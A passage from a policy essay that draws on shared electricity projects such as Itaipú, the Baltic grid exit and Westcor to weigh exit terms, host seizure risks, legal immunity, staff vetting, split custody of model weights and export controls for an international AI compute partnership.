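This account comes from the side that lost the votes. The other five members may have had good reasons each time, and a regulator that any one member could overrule would not be much use. The lack of an appeal is harder to defend. A compute partnership that decides by majority should let the losing member appeal to another body, and should agree beforehand that the board will follow that body's decision.

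More than five years of the ten-year notice period have passed, and Guatemala is still bound by the treaty. The president who gave notice left office in January 2024. Guatemalans will have voted for a new president at least twice before the exit takes effect, and a future government could take a different view of leaving.

Fernández thought ten years was, if anything, a tight schedule for Guatemala's withdrawal, because the country has to settle what happens to its stake in the company that owns the regional line and on what terms it will trade as an outsider. Fernández put the stake at a sixth of the company's assets, but the company has nine equal shareholders, so a ninth is closer. Either way, Guatemala would still own part of a line that other countries regulate.

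### Westcor and the Congo's change of plan

Westcor had no such restraint. In October 2004 the Democratic Republic of Congo, Angola, Namibia, Botswana and South Africa signed a memorandum to build Inga III, a 3,500-megawatt hydroelectric plant on the Congo River, with more than 3,000 kilometres of lines to carry the power south. Their national utilities became shareholders in Westcor, a joint company registered in Botswana. The project was expected to cost about €5 billion.

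In 2009 the Congolese government decided to develop Inga III with private investors instead, preferring the mining company BHP Billiton, which wanted the power for an aluminium smelter. The other partners redesigned the project around two Angolan rivers, and the Congo later proposed a new scheme with different neighbours, but the shareholders eventually gave up. BHP Billiton dropped its smelter in 2012, and Inga III remains unbuilt.

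The Congo had almost nothing to lose by leaving because construction had not started. It owned the river, and the partners had only a memorandum, a shareholders' agreement and some studies. Partners in a compute facility would be in the same position between choosing a host and ordering the chips, when a cloud company may well make the host a better offer. They could ask the host for a deposit, which it would forfeit if it gave the site or its power connection to a private developer.

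### The Baltic states leave Russia's grid

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania inherited power systems that were synchronized with Russia's. Under a 2001 agreement with Russia and Belarus, controllers in Moscow kept the frequency steady for all five countries. The three Baltic states stopped buying Russian electricity in May 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but stayed on the Russian grid for almost three more years because they still depended on Moscow for frequency control.

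The Baltic grid operators gave notice in July 2024 that they would not renew their grid agreement with Russia and Belarus. On 8 February 2025 they disconnected, ran the three Baltic systems on their own for a day, and joined the continental European grid through Poland on 9 February, without blackouts.

The Baltic states gave about seven months' notice before leaving the Russian grid, but they had been preparing for about 18 years, counting from their prime ministers' decision in 2007. The programme cost around €1.6 billion, or about €270 for each of their six million people, and the EU paid about three quarters of it. Much of the money went on stronger lines and on synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that steady the grid's frequency without generating power. Consumers also pay for reserves that the Russian grid used to supply.

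The Baltic states' exit is the most successful of the cases here, and it needed a richer group of countries that was willing to admit them and pay most of the cost. A country that wanted to leave an American-led compute partnership would have no obvious equivalent group to join. It might own its data centre and still rely on a foreign supplier for chips, security updates and the software that runs the cluster, much as the Baltic states still relied on Moscow after they stopped buying its power.

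### Norway's quarrel over its cables

Norway's government faces opposition from its own voters over power trading. In 2021 the country opened undersea cables to Germany and Britain, each able to carry 1,400 megawatts. Prices in southern Norway then rose sharply, as they did across Europe, and many Norwegians concluded that they were exporting cheap hydropower and importing German and British prices. The war in Ukraine and dry weather explain a good part of the rise, but the cables do link the markets. In December 2024, low wind in Germany helped push prices in southern Norway to their highest since 2009.

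Norway is not in the EU, but it applies most of the EU's single-market rules under the European Economic Area agreement. The Centre Party, the junior partner in government, left on 30 January 2025 because it wanted to refuse three EU energy directives that the Labour Party was ready to adopt. Labour then governed alone and promised not to replace the two oldest of the four cables to Denmark when they reached the end of their working life in 2026. Labour won the election that September. From October, households could choose a fixed, state-backed electricity price, which eased the dispute somewhat.

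Norway cut back its power sharing by choosing not to replace an old cable, without breaking a contract or switching off a working one. This is the easiest way to share less. The host of a shared compute facility would face the same choice about every four years, when the chips needed replacing. If electricity bills had risen, voters there might press for sharing less, as Pennsylvania's governor did when he threatened to leave PJM. A fixed electricity price for local households, paid for by the facility, would cost far less than losing the site.

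### Itaipú, half each

Brazil and Paraguay jointly own the Itaipú dam on their border in equal shares. Their 1973 treaty gives neither country the right to leave unilaterally. Ten of the dam's 20 turbines generate at 50 hertz, the frequency of Paraguay's grid, and the other ten at 60 hertz, the frequency of Brazil's.

Paraguay uses much less than its half, and the treaty obliges it to let Brazil have the rest. Under Annex C, the financial part of the treaty, the plant sells power at cost and Brazil pays Paraguay a fixed compensation on top for the unused share. Paraguayans have long complained that they receive far less than the market price. In 2009 Brazil agreed to triple the compensation, to about $360 million a year, but it kept the exclusive right to buy the unused share.

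The two governments could revise Annex C starting in August 2023, 50 years after the treaty came into force. The plant had just paid off its construction debt. Payments on that debt had made up most of its costs, so a cost-based price would have dropped steeply. Brazil wanted cheap power, while Paraguay wanted a high price because it could spend the surplus. In May 2024 they compromised on $19.28 a month per kilowatt until the end of 2026 and promised to revise the annex soon. In April 2025, Paraguay suspended the talks after reports that Brazil's intelligence agency had spied on its officials.

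The revision is unfinished. In November 2026 the governments agreed to fix the price by 31 December and postpone the annex until 2027, according to 5Días' *Itaipú definirá su tarifa antes del 31 de diciembre con Brasil*. On 4 December the presidents arranged for their negotiators to meet in Brasília on the 16th to work on both (Ríos and Garay Caballero, 2026, *Paraguay y Brasil acuerdan retomar este mes las negociaciones sobre Itaipú*). Under the revision, Paraguay would contract directly in the Brazilian market instead of handing over its unused power on rigid terms (5Días' *Itaipú y la ingeniería de los acuerdos*).

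A legislature may reject an agreement after governments sign it. Pedro Ferreira, a former head of Paraguay's state utility and former Itaipú board member, warned that Brazil's Congress would reject an annex signed now, because supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro had gained seats in October's elections (Bogarín (2026), in *Itaipú*).

Itaipú has generated power since 1984 through dictatorship, democracy and an espionage scandal, so the arrangement is durable. But it is also a poor deal that one party has been unable to leave. The revision of its terms is more than three years late, a delay that would take up most of the life of a set of AI chips. Partners in a compute facility should let a member sell unused time to any other member at whatever price they agree. They should also write down the price that applies if talks fail, so that neither side gains by stalling.

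### What kept the pools together

| Case | Terms for leaving or revising | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | Ten years' notice | Still a member; exit due July 2031 |
| Westcor | A memorandum and a shareholders' agreement | The site's owner withdrew; project abandoned |
| Baltic states | Non-renewal of the operators' agreement | Left in February 2025, after 18 years' preparation |
| Norway | A cable's working life; parliament's votes on EU rules | Government split; no replacement promised for two old cables |
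| Itaipú | Both governments must agree | Plant running; revision more than three years late |

The long notice period for withdrawal has probably done the most to keep Central America's power market together. It gives later governments a chance to reverse a decision to leave and gives everyone else time to plan, but it does not make an unhappy member cooperate.

Members also have a reason to stay when their equipment is worth little outside the pool. Paraguay's half of the turbines would be almost useless without Brazilian customers, and the Central American line runs through six countries and would be useless to any one of them alone. The Congo had made no comparable investment in Westcor. Chips give members much less reason to stay, because a departing member could rent them out within days.

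Outside lenders also help hold shared projects together. Governments guaranteed the loans for the Central American line, so leaving the market does not cancel the debt. The Kariba dam is an older example. When Rhodesia's white-minority government broke away from Britain in 1965, the dam's only power station was on the Rhodesian bank and supplied much of the power for Zambia's copper mines. The two countries were enemies, and the border closed in 1973. But a World Bank loan for the dam had to be repaid and Rhodesia had few other customers, and the power kept flowing. Zambia still built its own station on the north bank.

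The evidence for an independent operator is weaker. Central America has had one, and Guatemala still gave notice that it would withdraw, partly because of the operator's voting arrangements. An independent operator in West Africa could not have kept Niger supplied while Nigeria owned both the dam and the line. Independence matters more in daily operation, where it stops a host from quietly favouring itself. Buyers from Eskom faced this problem during the years of shortage, when Eskom both sold the power and decided how to share it.

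### What a host gains by seizing the machine

A government that takes over a shared site keeps the chips on its soil and loses its claim to chips elsewhere. Its gain is the share of the facility's chips it hosts minus the share it was already entitled to use.

| Arrangement | Hosted | Entitled to | Gain from seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, three equal partners | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Three equal sites, three equal partners | 33% | 33% | 0 |
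| Belfield's partnership, if allies paid 40% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Forethought's plan, if machine time followed ownership | 50% | 52% | −2% |

Forethought would put half the compute outside the United States, which on this measure leaves Washington with nothing to gain from seizing the half it hosts. Three hosts with a third each would be equally safe from one another. But splitting the compute makes very large training runs harder, so this security would slow the partners down.

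The sum leaves out, among other things, the diplomatic damage from the seizure and the value of any model stored at the site. It also assumes that the host wants the chips. A host that only wanted to pressure its partners could cut the power instead. A month without power would cost the owners of €13 billion of chips around €270 million in lost value.

Wealthy democracies do take control of foreign-owned technology. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency supply law to take charge of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November, so having plants in China protected the owner more than the Dutch courts had.

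Governments do not always honour a foreign stake in a sensitive plant, either. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion to Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, and took an indirect stake of about 10 per cent. After the 1979 revolution Iran cancelled its contracts but later asked for its uranium, and France refused. The two countries settled the loan dispute in 1991, but Iran never received any enriched uranium.

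### Immunity for the site

A treaty can make a facility legally separate from its host. French and Swiss police may not enter CERN's premises without its consent, and national courts generally cannot seize its property. Itaipú has a similar status, and Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the country's audit court could not inspect the dam's accounts alone, only jointly with Paraguay.

Full immunity would be a mistake for an AI site, because neighbours would have good reason to fear a laboratory that no regulator could enter. ITER, the fusion project, is a better precedent. Its property and archives are legally protected, but it must follow French nuclear safety rules. A compute facility could be immune from seizure and from searches of its models but still answer to the host's safety inspectors, perhaps with an inspector from another member state present.

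The host agreement should also cover electricity. In its 1947 agreement with the United Nations, the United States promised that if public services to the New York headquarters were interrupted, it would give the UN's needs the same priority as those of its own essential agencies. Nigeria had made no similar promise to Niger.

Immunity mostly protects a facility from the host's courts, tax office and police in ordinary times. It does not stop soldiers, and it depends on the host's willingness to keep its word. In 2025 the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials who were due to attend the UN General Assembly, despite the UN Headquarters Agreement.

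### Staff from many countries

A jointly owned laboratory has to decide who may see its most valuable work, and lax vetting by one member puts all of them at risk. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded in the early 1970s. Britain and West Germany had no part in clearing him, but he got access to centrifuge designs and took them home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme.

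Urenco later had American staff operate the centrifuges at its New Mexico plant without giving them access to the machines' inner workings. An AI facility could similarly let most researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy its weights. Interpretability researchers would need more access, so they would be a smaller group that every member of the facility could vet.

The host country's own rules may be the first obstacle to shared access. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. When Washington ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals off two of its models, the company had to switch off both models for everyone. A similar order at a joint laboratory in the United States could shut the other members' scientists out of a project their governments had paid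 for.

Participating countries can also fall out. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's member states let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024, which affected around 500 scientists attached to Russian institutes. Some continued their work at CERN by joining institutes elsewhere. CERN could allow this because its results are public. A frontier laboratory would need a rule on whether citizens of a departing country may stay as individuals, and it would be wise to write that rule before a specific case arises.

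### Who keeps the weights

The seizure calculation above does not apply to a model. A host with only a tenth of the chips has the whole model if it holds a complete copy of the weights. Its partners also have the model, so they have lost nothing that the host could return.

Forethought proposes splitting control of the encrypted weights so that any six of the nine founders could unlock them together. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the encryption key as the starting value of a curve described by six numbers. Each founder gets one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five reveal nothing about the key because they are consistent with every possible value.

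When a founder leaves, the other eight can decrypt the weights, encrypt them again under a new key and hand out new shares. The departing founder's old share is then useless, provided everyone has deleted the old encrypted copies. If the departing founder kept a copy, it would still need five former partners to help decrypt it.

The scheme also gives any four founders the power to lock the other five out of a model they have paid for. A higher threshold makes theft harder and deadlock more likely. When hospitals and tax offices use a model, a deadlock could be worse than a leak. The founders could require only five key shares to unlock models already in public use, and six or seven for new ones.

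Splitting the key protects a stored model quite well but a running one much less. Chips cannot run a model that stays encrypted, so the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model is running. Some processors keep the readable copy inside a protected area, but in 2025 researchers broke several of these protections using cheap equipment and physical access to the machine, which a host state has.

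The partners should rely partly on exit terms instead. Suppose a member must give a year's notice and, during that year, can use only the models that existed when it gave notice. The best open models trail the best closed models by three to six months on general tests, so by the time the member left, it could probably download something as good for free. A copy of the old weights would give it little commercial advantage, and refusing one would be mostly spite. The partners should keep models with dangerous abilities on the shared machines from the start, because a copy would still be dangerous a year later.

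A departing country's share of the machine itself is easier to settle. In the three-country example used for dividing costs, country C had paid $1.42 billion. If C left after a year and its chips had lost 40 per cent of their value, its share would be worth about $850 million. The others could buy it out at that price, less anything C still owed. They should pay in instalments, which would also give C a reason to behave well as it leaves.

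### A veto from outside

The government with the most power over a shared facility may not be a member. American export rules cover advanced AI chips made in Taiwan with American technology, wherever they end up. The US government can attach conditions to the sale, such as who may use the chips and where they may be installed. If the facility broke up, a member that wanted to take its own chips home might need an American licence.

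Unlike Nigeria's cut, a supplier's embargo would leave the machine running, so there would be no blackouts and the partners would have time to respond. But they could not replace the machine, and within two years its size relative to chip sales would fall to about a sixth of what it was. An embargo would therefore put little pressure on the partners in a two-week crisis, but a great deal in a dispute that lasted for years.

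Japan had a similar problem with nuclear fuel. It needed American consent to reprocess fuel that had come from the United States, and in 1977 the Carter administration objected to the opening of a Japanese plant. An agreement that took effect in 1988 replaced case-by-case permission with 30 years of advance consent, which Washington could suspend only on serious grounds. A compute partnership should seek similar consent, even ahead of a discount on the hardware, through one licence that lasts the lifetime of the facility and covers repairs, replacement chips and staff of every member nationality.

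Washington would probably want security standards and a say over new members in return. The partners might also use the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese hold on chipmaking as leverage, but those countries would have to agree to do this on behalf of the others while relying on American protection. The EU's letters of intent with American chip companies cannot bind the US government, which issues the licences.

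### How the four designs hold up

A single jointly owned facility is the most exposed to its host, yet the proposals address this case least. The Centre for Future Generations' plan has an advantage because it allows up to five campuses. If their sizes roughly matched what each host paid, no host would gain much by seizing its own campus. Spreading the campuses would also satisfy governments that want the money spent at home, although it would hamper the largest training runs. The Blueprint's few core facilities would also need to be sized roughly in line with what their hosts paid. A laboratory that only does safety research is in much less danger, since its published findings would survive the loss of the building.

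A federation of linked national machines copes best with a member's exit, because the member that leaves takes its own computer and the others keep theirs. Its weakness, as Norway shows, is that a government can share a little less each year without breaking any promise. EuroHPC limits this by tying the EU's share of computing time to money the EU has already paid, and for the planned gigafactories a public body must approve a sale or the removal of critical assets from the EU. All the machines would still depend on foreign chips, so a federation spreads the risk from its hosts but not from its suppliers.

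In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, Belfield's model for an American-led partnership, for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion by its own account and made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. It received no aircraft, and the Pentagon expected to spend some $500–600 million on finding other suppliers. Washington's security worry was reasonable, as the Russian radars might have gathered data on the jet. But Turkey's role in production did not prevent its removal, which is discouraging for allies who hope that contributing parts or researchers would protect them. They would do better with refund terms in the founding agreement and some of the compute on their own soil.

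Countries that refuse to share a facility don't have to worry about a host government or negotiate terms for leaving. They are customers, and if they rely on one supplier, they are in roughly Niger's position. Their backup is an open model running on domestic chips, which, like a diesel generator, is worse than the main supply but much better than nothing. Countries that want an international inspectorate instead still face the host-state problem, because inspectors have to get into data centres that governments control. The inspectors would need guaranteed entry, visas that the host cannot refuse, and a right to keep their records if a government expels them.
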